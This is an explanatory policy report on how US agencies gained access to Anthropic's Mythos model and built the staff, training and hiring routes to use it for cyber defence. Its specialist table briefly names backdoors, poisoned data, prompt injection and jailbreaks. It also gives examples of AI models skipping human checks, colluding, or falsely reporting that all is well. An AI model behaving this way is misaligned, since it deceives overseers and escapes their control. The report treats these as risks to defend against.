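# How governments build the capacity to use and defend against frontier AI models

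## Access to a frontier model and the capacity to use it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them. By 2026, the best could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so they mattered to every agency that attacks or defends computer networks. An agency has *access* to a frontier model when it has permission and the technical means to send it work. It has the *capacity* to use the model when it also has the staff, computing power, connected data, tests and procedures needed to get results from it. An agency may gain access months before it has the rest, or the other way around.

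Running a trained model is called inference, and customers usually pay for it by the token, a fragment of a word. The US company Anthropic priced its Mythos Preview model at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so a job that read 100 million tokens of code and wrote 10 million of analysis would cost $3,750, much less than the wages of the people who must check the output. For long jobs, the user sets the model up as an agent, which works through many steps with software tools. For example, it might open a file, run a program, read the error and try again. The software around the model, called scaffolding, supplies the tools, data and instructions and limits what the agent may access. Most frontier models run only on machines that their developers or large cloud companies control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. This is convenient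 on a classified network, which holds secret information and is kept apart from the public internet, but the best open-weight models trail the frontier.

In the United States many bodies share the work.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Helps protect civilian federal networks, and infrastructure such as the power grid and water utilities |
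| National Security Agency (NSA) | Collects signals intelligence and protects national security systems; belongs to the Defense Department |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Tests frontier models, from within the Commerce Department |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Sets budget and management rules for agencies; home of the federal chief information officer |
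| Director of National Intelligence | Oversees the intelligence agencies |
| Department of War | The Defense Department, under the name the White House now uses |
| Office of Personnel Management | Sets federal hiring rules and runs talent programmes |
| Agency chief information officers (CIOs) | Run each agency's computer systems and answer for their security |

### Who had Mythos, and when

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical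 software. They were to use it for defensive work, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Giving a powerful model only to selected users, usually defenders, for a limited time is called managed access. It was uncertain how long that time would be, but Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic had also briefed CISA and the Commerce Department, but did not give them the model as part of the briefing.

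The federal government was badly placed to ask for access. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous lethal weapons or surveillance of Americans. President Trump had also told agencies to remove the company's tools within six months. In mid-April, the federal chief information officer, Gregory Barbaccia, told stakeholders in an email that the administration was working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards before "potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that an OMB spokesperson then denied that any policy change was under way.

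The NSA was using Mythos Preview despite the Pentagon's label. *Scoop* (2026), which Axios published on 19 April, cited two sources who said the agency had the model. The NSA's British counterparts said they had it through the UK's AI Security Institute. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* reported that CISA did not have the model. By then, CAISI was reportedly testing it and the Treasury was negotiating for access. Banks and power companies look to CISA for warnings about hacking, but it had no hands-on knowledge of the tool that worried them most. Axios could not establish whether turmoil inside CISA had slowed its efforts to get access.

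CISA got access to the full Mythos Preview model in June, about nine weeks after Anthropic's announcement. Officials had been discussing whether to make CISA the hub that scans other agencies' networks with Mythos, and *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Washington Technology, 2026) reported that a White House official described its access as "imminent". *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by 17 June the agency had had the model for about a week but still lacked clear guidance from the White House on what to do with it. By the shorter end of Graham's estimate, the nine-week delay had cut roughly a third from the head start that managed access was meant to provide.

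Access has kept changing since. Also in June, Anthropic switched off the newer Mythos 5 for all customers to comply with a government directive on foreign users. In October the company opened three tiers of access for security professionals, all including Mythos 5.1.

### What the technology officers lacked

Outside the intelligence agencies, federal CIOs spent the spring waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos model or for guidance on using it. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* cites five anonymous people familiar with their complaints. Some CIOs wanted to know why they had no access, while others wanted direction on how to scan a network with the model once they had it. One source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said many CIOs "are arbitrarily blocked". Another said nobody had briefed them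 on Mythos. Anthropic briefed federal CIOs in early May. ONCD did not comment, but one of the five sources said the office had lobbied for wider access in some cases.

The same person, whom the article identifies only as the fourth, warned that access alone was "not some magical silver bullet". Agencies would still have to validate the vulnerabilities the model flagged and decide how to respond. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, similarly told reporters in June that "nothing's a magic wand" for fixing vulnerabilities and that agencies faced "a training curve".

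Some CIOs had meanwhile begun building capacity without the model. A source who had talked with at least three of them said they knew they could not wait for access, and were working with industry to patch faster, learn of new vulnerabilities sooner and automate more of the repair work. If they succeeded, their offices would benefit more from later access than an office that had only pressed for it.

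Differing accounts of a test on classified systems show why even headline findings need validation. Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. A US official later gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. In this account, the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in tests with intelligence agencies, which does not mean it could exploit them in that time. Defenders need to know which account is right before they decide what to shut down, what to patch immediately and what can wait, and only skilled people with access to the systems can find out.

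### Why access needs complements

*Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) argues that a head start with a frontier model helps only those who use it to build up talent, funding and institutional capacity. The paper calls these the complements of access, meaning things that raise its value. Models have made it much quicker to find flaws, but repair is still slow, because developers must test each patch for conflicts and system administrators must then install it without taking services down. A faulty update can cause wide disruption, as one from the security firm CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. Managed access gives defenders time to work through the backlog, but that time is limited, since past trends put open-weight models about eight months behind the frontier, and hostile states may build or steal similar models.

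They use "institutional capacity" to mean the ability of an organisation such as a hospital or utility to supervise a new tool and fit it into its operations without interrupting them. This requires what they call a "trust layer" of tacit knowledge and software, which takes time to build. They call for a government programme to triage defenders, turn models into usable tools and distribute them.

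The argument rests largely on an analogy with Covid-19 vaccines and mainly concerns poorly resourced organisations, such as water utilities and port authorities, rather than security agencies. A report about the NSA bears on whether it extends to security agencies too. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use and customise Mythos, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers assisted in live operations. If the report is right, an agency with a large technical workforce of its own still wanted the developer's staff as well as its model.

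CISA's position was weaker. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left that year. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said the agency lacked "the bench strength" to play its usual role in policy. Its acting director had told staff of plans to hire more than 300 people, but the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 positions.

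Yet within about a month of getting Mythos, CISA was scanning government code with it and had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to sources in *US Cyber Agency Is Using Anthropic’s Mythos to Audit Government Code* (2026), a Reuters story in Insurance Journal. This counts against any strong version of the complements argument, under which a depleted agency should have got little from the model. But CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team did the scanning, and it already carried out security assessments and hacking exercises across government, so the agency had kept the complement this job required. The sources also gave no figures for the vulnerabilities and did not say how many had been fixed. The episode suggests that a small expert team can start finding flaws quickly, but it is unclear whether the agencies that own the code can keep up with the repairs.

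### The risks of waiting and of hurrying

More than a year before these events, Lizka Vaintrob of the research organisation Forethought had argued in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that slow government adoption of AI is itself a danger. She noted that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and that the Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies furthest behind. She attributed the slow adoption to too few technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, heavy legal requirements, and officials who risk a good deal and gain little by trying something new. She expected the gap to widen, because organisations that use AI well learn how to use more of it, and because the same delay leaves governments further behind as progress speeds up.

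Vaintrob gives three reasons why government adoption of AI matters. A government without good AI tools may be unable to respond to crises that AI causes. It may also lose the ability to oversee companies and other groups that have such tools. Finally, an agency that holds off for years is likely to adopt AI in a rush after a shock, with less testing, less in-house expertise and less bargaining power with suppliers.

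Vaintrob also takes seriously the opposing worry that hurried adoption creates new risks. Whoever controls a government's AI systems might use them to reach sensitive data or steer decisions. Agencies might use unreliable systems where failure would be catastrophic, for example in automated military processes that could escalate a conflict. Rival states might see American adoption as a threat and speed up their own. She concedes that even steady adoption could backfire if it made officials less alert to the risks. She recommends judging measures one by one and favouring those that help with both speed and safety, such as technical hiring, better data management and controlled environments for testing.

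Events in the spring of 2026 fit her account fairly well. Civilian agencies lagged the intelligence agencies, and then CISA went from having no access to auditing government code within weeks, during an alarm and without clear instructions. There is no public evidence that this haste did harm. But she had also acknowledged that the gap might close if adoption became a top national priority, and in June the White House moved to make it one.

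### NSPM-11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026, replacing the Biden administration's equivalent. It has four pillars. *Adoption* means giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay. *Adaptation* means fitting commercial or open-source AI to each mission, and building in-house where commercial products will not do. *Assurance* means that systems must be reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. *Accountability* means that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use. The president gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for advanced computing, including high-security facilities and an AI test range. They had 120 days, until early October, to revise procurement so that agencies can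 quickly take on models from several vendors. By the same deadline they were to start exchanges of data and models between secure networks, begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, create a training curriculum and submit standard testing methods. The president also ordered agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff.

Most of these orders call for plans, methods and new procedures, and the whole memorandum depends on the money Congress appropriates. It covers only agencies with a national security role, so it may do little for a civilian CIO with an ageing payroll system. Reactions differed on whether it strikes the balance Vaintrob wanted. The privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that it "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while speeding deployment.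 Two former officials were more favourable in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, where their main doubt was about execution. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, read the memorandum as requiring both speed and safeguards, but warned that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, saw more continuity than change from the Biden policy and asked whether this White House would carry out its own language on accountability.

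### From access to results

An agency that has just received a model has a chain of tasks ahead of it, and a failure at one link can waste the work done on the others:

1. **People.** The agency decides which specialists it needs, trains the staff it has, and brings in and clears outsiders for the rest.
2. **Computing power.** It finds machines for inference, on a classified network where the data are secret.
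3. **Connection.** It approves the model, links it to the data and tools the job requires, and prepares for the day when a supplier withdraws or replaces it.
4. **Testing.** It evaluates the model on its own tasks before deployment, and again as the model and its scaffolding change.
5. **Use.** Analysts, operators and commanders work with the model and check what it produces.
6. **Repair.** Technical teams confirm the flaws that the model reports, then write, test and install the fixes.
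7. **Detection.** Defenders watch for attackers who have similar models, and respond when one gets in.
8. **Measurement.** The agency finds out whether its intelligence improved or its networks became harder to break into, which a count of user accounts or reported flaws cannot establish.

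## Deciding which specialists are needed and training existing staff

An agency has to know what work it wants done before it can decide whom to hire or train. In a skills inventory, managers list specific tasks, then the skills each task requires, then the people who already have those skills. The agency can then train, borrow or recruit people to fill the gaps. A task like "use AI for cyber defence" is too vague to show which skills are needed. A more specific task, such as "search the benefits system's code for flaws and fix the serious ones within 30 days", requires someone to run the model, someone to confirm that the flaws are real, and programmers who know that system.

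*Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the legal research group LawAI, recommends that every federal agency make an inventory of its AI security staff and send the results to the Office of Personnel Management. The inventory should record each person's security clearance, training and experience of combining AI with fields such as biosecurity. LawAI also recommends that agencies identify the specialists who already work for them on contract, because those people have clearances and know the systems, and check whether their contracts allow them to switch to other work in a crisis. Agencies should also check whether their recruiters know enough to tell a good model evaluator from a bad one. It would also help to record when each person last did the work and how many hours a week they could spare, since an expert with no free time can't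 fill a gap.

Congress has had trouble finding out whether CISA has done such an analysis. At a January 2026 hearing covered by Cybersecurity Dive, Representative James Walkinshaw asked Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, who replied that "capability is measured by outcomes, not head count". Two months earlier, Gottumukkala had told staff in a memo that Cybersecurity Dive obtained that a vacancy rate of about 40% in key mission areas was hampering the agency. Outcomes are ultimately the right test, but an agency that has lost its only expert on power-station controls may not notice until an attacker gets into a power station's systems. In September, Walkinshaw and two other senior House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to check whether it still has the people, training and certifications for its work, including threat hunting, incident response and the risks from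 AI. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) notes that such "force structure assessments" are more common in the military.

### Nine kinds of AI security specialist

LawAI offers a typology as a shared vocabulary for these inventories. The main text has eight categories, and the detailed version in an appendix adds a ninth, security engineering. LawAI also describes seven imagined crises, such as hackers stealing a model that can help design pathogens, or a hostile state planting a hidden trigger in the AI that defends the power grid, and lists the categories the government would need to call on in each. The last column below counts how often each category appears.

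| Category | What the specialists do | What fails without them | Crises, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model behaves as it does, and develop ways to control it | Nobody can explain why a threat-warning system began to skip its human checks, or say whether it is safe to switch back on | 6 |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do, attack it to find weaknesses, and trace a bad output to its cause | The agency cannot judge how dangerous a stolen model is, or whether its own model is good enough for a job | 7 |
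| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study how agents affect one another, and interrupt collusion and runaway feedback | Each agent passes its own tests, and faults that arise only between agents go unnoticed | 4 |
| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Watch running models, return to an earlier version, and shut systems down safely | Operators cannot stop a faulty model without also stopping the service that depends on it | 4 |
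| Adversarial defence | Prevent and remove poisoned training data and backdoors, the hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour | A compromised model ignores an attacker's probes and reports that all is well | 4 |
| Application-layer security | Guard against prompt injection, in which hostile text hijacks a model's instructions, and jailbreaks, which get round its safeguards | A hostile email can make an agent leak files | 0 |
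| Data integrity and forensics | Trace where data came from, and detect tampering or secrets in training data | The agency cannot tell which secrets a model has absorbed, or which records corrupted its answers | 4 |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check controls against official standards, and write the formal argument that a system is safe for its purpose | The official who must approve the system has no evidence to rely on | 1 |
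| Security engineering | Secure data centres, the development process and a model's weights (its trained parameters) | An intruder can copy the model, or alter it before the agency installs it | 0 |

Evaluators appear in all seven of LawAI's crises, so an agency that can afford only one specialist has a good case for choosing an evaluator. Evaluators are also useful outside crises, for deciding whether a new model is better than the old one. Some kinds of security engineer appear in none of the seven, but this deserves less weight because LawAI listed the people who respond to crises, and security engineers mostly prevent them. The absence of application-layer security specialists is still odd, because one of the crises begins with a jailbroken model, which is their subject. An agency that lets an AI agent read outside email or web pages should want one of these specialists early.

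LawAI expects these specialists to join a wider team that includes experts in other fields, so its typology leaves out many of the roles that everyday use requires. The most important omission is the subject expert, such as a linguist or malware analyst, who can tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Integration engineers connect the model to the agency's data and tools. Data stewards know what the records mean, how reliable they are and who may see them. Lawyers establish whether the agency may send those records to a model or scan a system that a contractor owns. Procurement officers are more important than such lists usually suggest, because somebody has to write and negotiate the contract clauses that NSPM-11 names as a way to stop suppliers from disabling or altering a system. Most agencies already employ people in several of these jobs, but those people often need training.

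### An example team

The hypothetical team below uses a model to search its own agency's code for flaws. Every number is an assumption.

| Role | Full-time staff | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | A ranked list of systems to scan |
| Lawyer, data steward and procurement officer | 0.5 in total | Written permission to scan, with limits on where the code may go |
| Integration engineer | 1 | A working agent, and the reports it produces |
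| Evaluator | 0.5 | An estimate of how much the model misses |
| Vulnerability analysts | 2 | Confirmed flaws, with a severity rating and steps to reproduce each one |
| Programmers from the office that owns the code | 2 | Tested and installed fixes |

Suppose the team lead chooses a benefits website. The lawyer confirms that the agency has the right to scan it, and the data steward strips passwords and personal records from a copy of the system. The evaluator plants 20 flaws in the copy, and the integration engineer sets the agent to work there so that it cannot harm the live site. If the agent finds 14 of the planted flaws, the team knows that it misses roughly three in ten flaws of that type, and that a clean result does not prove the site is safe. The analysts then try to reproduce each of the agent's other reports. They discard the false ones and merge the duplicates before passing the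 rest on, because programmers who receive many bad reports soon stop reading them. The programmers write and test a fix and install it on the live site. An analyst then repeats the original attack on a patched copy, and the lead closes the case only if the attack fails.

Now suppose that an analyst needs two hours to check a report, that one report in three is real, and that a fix takes 12 hours to write, test and install. Everyone has 30 productive hours a week. The two analysts can check 30 reports a week and confirm 10 flaws, but the two programmers can fix only five. After ten weeks the agency has a list of 50 unfixed flaws in its website, which would be very useful to an attacker who stole it. More computing power or a third analyst would only make the list longer.

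Each real flaw takes 18 hours of skilled work, with six spent checking three reports and 12 spent on the fix. The four people have 120 hours a week between them, so they could fix six or seven flaws a week if the analysts spent some of their time on repairs. Teaching two people part of a related job would thus increase the number of flaws fixed by about a third. If the model drafts good fixes and the 12 hours fall to three, checking becomes the bottleneck, and the lead should move people from repairs to checking. The agency should redo this calculation whenever it gets a new model.

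### Training the staff an agency already has

NSPM-11 leaves its training curriculum to the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, who must coordinate it with existing federal courses on AI and cybersecurity. The White House wants staff to be able to use AI systems in line with the rules, and to keep up with what the most advanced models can and cannot do and what this means for national security. Keeping up implies regular refreshers, since a course may be wrong about the limits of the most advanced models within a year. The two officials have wide discretion over everything else, because the memorandum does not define the "relevant personnel", set a number of hours or require a test.

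The Pentagon has gone further for its cybersecurity staff. On 17 November 2026 Mark Gorak, who oversees cyber workforce matters in the office of its chief information officer, announced that all of its cybersecurity roles would have AI as "a fundamental requirement in training". The department now defines 79 such roles, up from 76 a year earlier (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*). These definitions partly serve as an inventory, since a manager can compare what a job requires with what its holder can do. The department is also 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, and its responses include training and exchanges with industry.

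Gorak also said the Pentagon is moving towards testing applicants for these jobs on a cyber range, a simulated network where they must carry out the tasks of the job under a strict time limit, with AI to help them. He said he did not care about their education or "30 years of experience". This seems sensible, because the technology is so new that few people have relevant credentials, though a timed exercise may favour fast workers over careful ones.

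Vincent reports no results from the AI training, but the department could use the same range to measure them. It cannot train everyone at once, so it could give an identical exercise to staff who have taken the course and to similar staff who are still waiting for it. If Gorak's total includes the vacancies, about 216,000 people are in post, and a 20-hour course for all of them would use 4.3 million hours, the equivalent of some 2,100 people working for a year. The course would take about 1% of each person's working year, so a lasting gain of just over 1% in useful output would make up for the time within a year. But a course that taught people to produce more without checking it could easily reduce useful output. The exercise should therefore include some wrong answers from the model, and the examiners should count how many each person accepts.

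Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has discussed a cybersecurity academy for the whole government that would combine and improve existing federal training programmes. By September his office had reportedly drafted an executive order to create it, Starks wrote.

### Staff losses at CISA and elsewhere

While agencies plan these courses, some have lost many of the people who might have taken or taught them. The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) gives official counts showing that CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, had 3,395 employees at the end of September 2024, 3,178 a year later and 2,285 at the end of March 2026, a loss of about a third in 18 months. An employee told Cybersecurity Dive in 2025 that the number had already fallen to around 2,200. People who accept a buyout often remain on the payroll for months, which may explain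 why the official count fell later. Neither source's figures include contractors, many of whom CISA lost when the government abruptly cancelled their contracts.

The department as a whole had about 228,000 civilian staff at both the start and end of that period. Its immigration enforcement agency grew from 20,606 to 30,102, while its Science and Technology Directorate, which funds research into cybersecurity among other subjects, shrank by a quarter, from 537 to 402. Cuts have also affected the Department of Agriculture, where an IT official said in October that they had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop when using AI, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*.

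CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same* (February 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work that CISA stopped. CISA cut its election security work early. It effectively closed the division that coordinated with foreign governments, companies, and state and local authorities. Two centres that shared threat information with state and local authorities also closed. Senior leaders left the programmes on ransomware, threat hunting and secure software design, and fewer people remained to write the rules that require infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. One industry source who used to meet top officials regularly could no longer get a reply. That same month, Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026) reported that a government shutdown threatened to slow the reporting rules further and weaken CISA's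 response to attacks.

Many of these critics are Democrats, former officials or people who now sell similar services, but the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee also said many of CISA's "best and brightest" had left. In the agency's defense, Gottumukkala told CyberScoop it would give priority to highly skilled technical staff. A former legislative affairs director said election security used to have more people than other sectors that needed help, and praised technical teams who had worked evenings and weekends on incidents the previous summer. CISA was also still publishing threat and vulnerability alerts.

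CISA's quick start with Mythos fits both sides' accounts. The remaining technical staff could find flaws, but the cuts had fallen heavily on the people who knew whom to call at a water utility or a state election office. A warning about a flaw does little good unless it reaches the person who can fix it. In the autumn, CISA was also missing from public discussion of a new White House task force on AI. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

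The administration could cut positions at CISA and still add staff, because many of the positions it plans to eliminate are already empty. Its 2027 budget request would eliminate 867 positions (766 full-time equivalents) but fund 2,865, which is 580 more than the number of people CISA had in March. In June, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that he wanted to recruit roughly 600 people over about 12 months once the Senate had confirmed a director, MeriTalk reported.

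So the administration's plans allow CISA to regain some of the staff it lost, but with a different mix of skills. The budget would end its work on election security and chemical plants and reduce the number of security advisers around the country, according to Cybersecurity Dive. It would also remove 120 of the 145 positions in the programme that manages partnerships with outside organisations, MeriTalk found. Congress may not agree, as it gave CISA $227 million more for 2026 than the president had requested. In August, House Democrats wrote to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that "little is known" about how the staff losses have affected CISA's programmes (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). Their letter asks the auditors to find out which programmes suffered and, according to Nextgov's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce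 cuts* (2026), what data CISA uses to make workforce decisions.

### A few experts or many competent users

An agency with a limited budget must choose how much to spend on a central team of specialists and how much on basic training for everyone else. One reason to favour the central team is that specialists are scarce. LawAI considers it prohibitively expensive for the government to keep hundreds of AI security specialists at salaries that compete with the private sector, so the few it has should work where many offices can call on them. (The next section covers pay and ways to bring in outsiders for short periods.) Basic training is also not enough for some of the work. For example, one specialist in adversarial defence might find a backdoor that ten people with a week's training could not.

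The case for training staff widely is that a central team creates work for other people. In the example above, the pace depended on programmers in the office that owned the code, and an agency with 30 such offices would need competent people in all of them. Subject knowledge is just as spread out. A central AI team cannot tell when a translation has missed a regional idiom, or when a spare-parts forecast makes no sense for a particular aircraft.

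On balance, a small central team should come first, because somebody has to learn what the model gets wrong before anyone can teach other staff. After that, the agency would do better to train people as they need it than to enrol everyone at once. For example, if the team plans to scan the payroll system in March, the payroll programmers should take the course in February. Other staff need little more at first than the rules on what they may send to a model and how to check its answers. The agency can use the backlog of confirmed but unrepaired flaws to decide where to fund the next salary. If the backlog is growing, another expert on the central team will add to it, so the money should go to the offices that do the repairs.

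## Hiring and clearing outside experts

Training alone is not enough, because most of the people who understand frontier models best work outside government. In 2025 CAISI had just over 20 staff, while the companies that build these models employed hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), in its report with LawAI, describes the government's AI security teams as capable but often small and overextended.

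Pay explains much of the imbalance. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, had a maximum of $195,200 a year, and the scale for the most senior appointees had a maximum of $250,600. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, compares these limits with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers in the AI industry. Leading researchers can earn millions. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but the total cannot exceed $250,600 unless OPM grants an exception called critical position pay.

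The pay gap matters much less for short periods of service. An engineer who left a $500,000 job for a permanent one at the top of the General Schedule would lose about $305,000 a year. An engineer who served for ten working days in a crisis would lose about $12,000, which an employer might well cover. People who serve briefly can also keep their knowledge up to date by spending the rest of the year working on the newest models.

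AI company staff have nearly the full range of skills, but governments can borrow other people more easily. Federally funded research centres, such as those run by RAND and MITRE, exist to serve the government and already employ many citizens with clearances. University researchers are less likely to hold shares in AI companies and have breaks in the academic year, but few are used to emergencies. Nonprofits such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, have small, highly specialised staffs. Some good independent researchers have only a bachelor's degree, so recruiters who look for doctorates may overlook them.

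### The routes into government

Once an agency has found the right person, it must choose a legal route to bring them in. The table compares five routes, as well as special government employee status, which an agency can add to some of them.

| Route or status | Who qualifies | Who pays | How long it takes | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Staff of universities, research centres and other nonprofits, after 90 days with their employer | Negotiable; the employer can pay everything | Usually 3–6 months, sometimes a year | Companies cannot take part, and the employer can end the loan at any time |
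| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone with the expertise, including company staff | The agency, at up to about $163,000 a year in 2025; or the person waives pay and keeps an outside salary | Possibly quick, but internal reviews can take months | The person may not do regular employees' work or cover staff shortages |
| Schedule A appointment | Varies by category; the one for critical needs is open to company staff | The agency | Usually weeks or months; perhaps days for a critical need | Critical-need appointments last at most 60 days in any 12 months |
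| Special government employee status | A temporary employee whom the agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year | The agency, the outside employer or both | Adds an ethics review to the hiring time | The main criminal law on conflicts of interest still applies |
| Contract | Staff of a firm that has a government contract | The agency pays the firm | Weeks to two months under an existing contract; several months or more for a new one | Contractors may not make the government's decisions |
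| Engineers lent by an AI company | Staff whom the company agrees to lend | The company, under the Pentagon's exchange programme | No published figure | The lender may also be the supplier |

To set up an IPA assignment, an agency first chooses a specific person, then certifies that the person's employer is eligible. It cannot certify the employer in advance, but other agencies can rely on the certification afterwards. Lawyers for the agency and the employer then agree on duties and pay, which may take days or a couple of weeks if the two have not worked together before. The agreement can last two years and be extended once for up to two more. The person may lead projects but not supervise federal staff. A charitable foundation can also cover the cost. Companies are not eligible, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, so this route misses the largest pool of experts.

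Expert and consultant appointments reach that pool, but they help least at the agencies that have lost the most staff. CISA employs people who look for vulnerabilities, so it could not appoint an outsider to do the same job, even with a third of its workforce gone. It could appoint one to do work that nobody there does, such as looking for a backdoor in a model. Reviewers must check that the duties of each post don't overlap with those of employees, and a rush of appointments could overwhelm reviewers at agencies that usually make very few. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, had nine unpaid experts and consultants in the 2021 fiscal year.

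Schedule A is a collection of exceptions to the normal competitive hiring process. One lets agencies hire for critical needs for 30 days, renewable for another 30. A second lets university faculty work up to 130 days a year, and a third supports fellowships and exchanges with industry for up to four years. The agency must pay the full government salary. The Office of Personnel Management can create new categories without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies that allows appointments longer than 60 days.

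Special government employee status matters mainly because it lets people keep their outside salary for the days they work for the government, which the law forbids for most federal employees. The agency decides who qualifies by estimating in good faith whether the person will serve no more than 130 days in the next year. If a crisis lasts longer than expected, the person keeps the status until the year ends.

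How quickly an agency can bring in contractors depends on the contracts it has already signed. Some contracts, especially in the intelligence agencies, let officials redirect the work when the mission changes. Others set general terms and let the agency order services as it needs them. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, has long used contracts of this second kind for emergencies. An agency with no existing contract can skip full competition if it shows "unusual and compelling urgency", but it still needs employees who know enough to judge the contractor's advice, because otherwise officials may approve whatever the contractor recommends.

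The Defense Department also has more flexible agreements for research and prototypes, which the government used widely during the Covid-19 pandemic. They suit a company that is helping to build a new defensive system, but an agency probably could not use one just to borrow people.

Finally, AI companies can lend their own engineers. The Anthropic staff reportedly working inside the NSA are the best-known example, but the terms of that arrangement are not public. The Pentagon has a formal Public-Private Talent Exchange, which Congress created to complement the IPA by admitting company staff for limited terms. Mahmood wants Congress to extend it to AI jobs across the government. Lent engineers know things that no other outsider does, such as how a model behaved in training and which settings make it fail, but they also have the most direct interest in whether the agency keeps buying it.

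### Clearances

Hiring and security clearance both cause delays. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented information (intelligence that only named people may see) takes at least six months and often a year or more. Investigators must interview the candidate's relatives, colleagues and neighbours, and there are too few investigators.

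An interim clearance can save several months by letting people start work after an initial check. But some agencies restrict interim holders so tightly that they can do little useful work. People who already have a clearance may wait weeks or months for another agency to accept it, even when the new job requires a lower level. A contractor's employee who goes 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

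Only US citizens can obtain a clearance. The rule is meant to keep secrets from people who might be loyal to another government or pressured by one. It also excludes many AI experts, since non-citizens earned 59% of the AI doctorates that US universities awarded in 2022. Some will become citizens later, but an agency cannot wait for that during a crisis. It can sometimes grant a non-citizen limited access, and one Schedule A category allows it to hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available. The simplest remedy is often to separate the secret work from the rest. For example, a non-citizen might test a copy of a faulty model that contains no government data, while someone with a clearance compares the results with intelligence reports.

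Past drug use counts against candidates because officials treat it as evidence about their reliability and willingness to follow rules. Most states now allow at least some use of marijuana, which remains illegal under federal law. All agencies work from the same written guidelines, but some tolerate almost no past use and others overlook anything from several years ago. Candidates therefore cannot predict the outcome, and some probably never apply. IAPS recommends consistent standards that reflect the actual risk, which might mean looking back over fewer years or granting more waivers. Even a strict rule would help if all agencies shared it, because people could find out whether they were likely to qualify before spending months on an application.

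### Shares and outside employers

Shareholding rules guard against officials using their position to enrich themselves. It is a crime for a federal employee, including a special government employee, to take a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of their outside employer. Technology companies often pay staff partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. These can create a conflict as soon as the company grants them, even if the employee cannot yet sell any shares.

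It is reasonable to require a permanent official to sell the shares, but an engineer who expects to serve for two weeks is unlikely to give up several years of promised shares. The agency can grant a waiver in some cases, or exclude the engineer from decisions that affect the company. Exclusion may be difficult if the company's own model caused the emergency.

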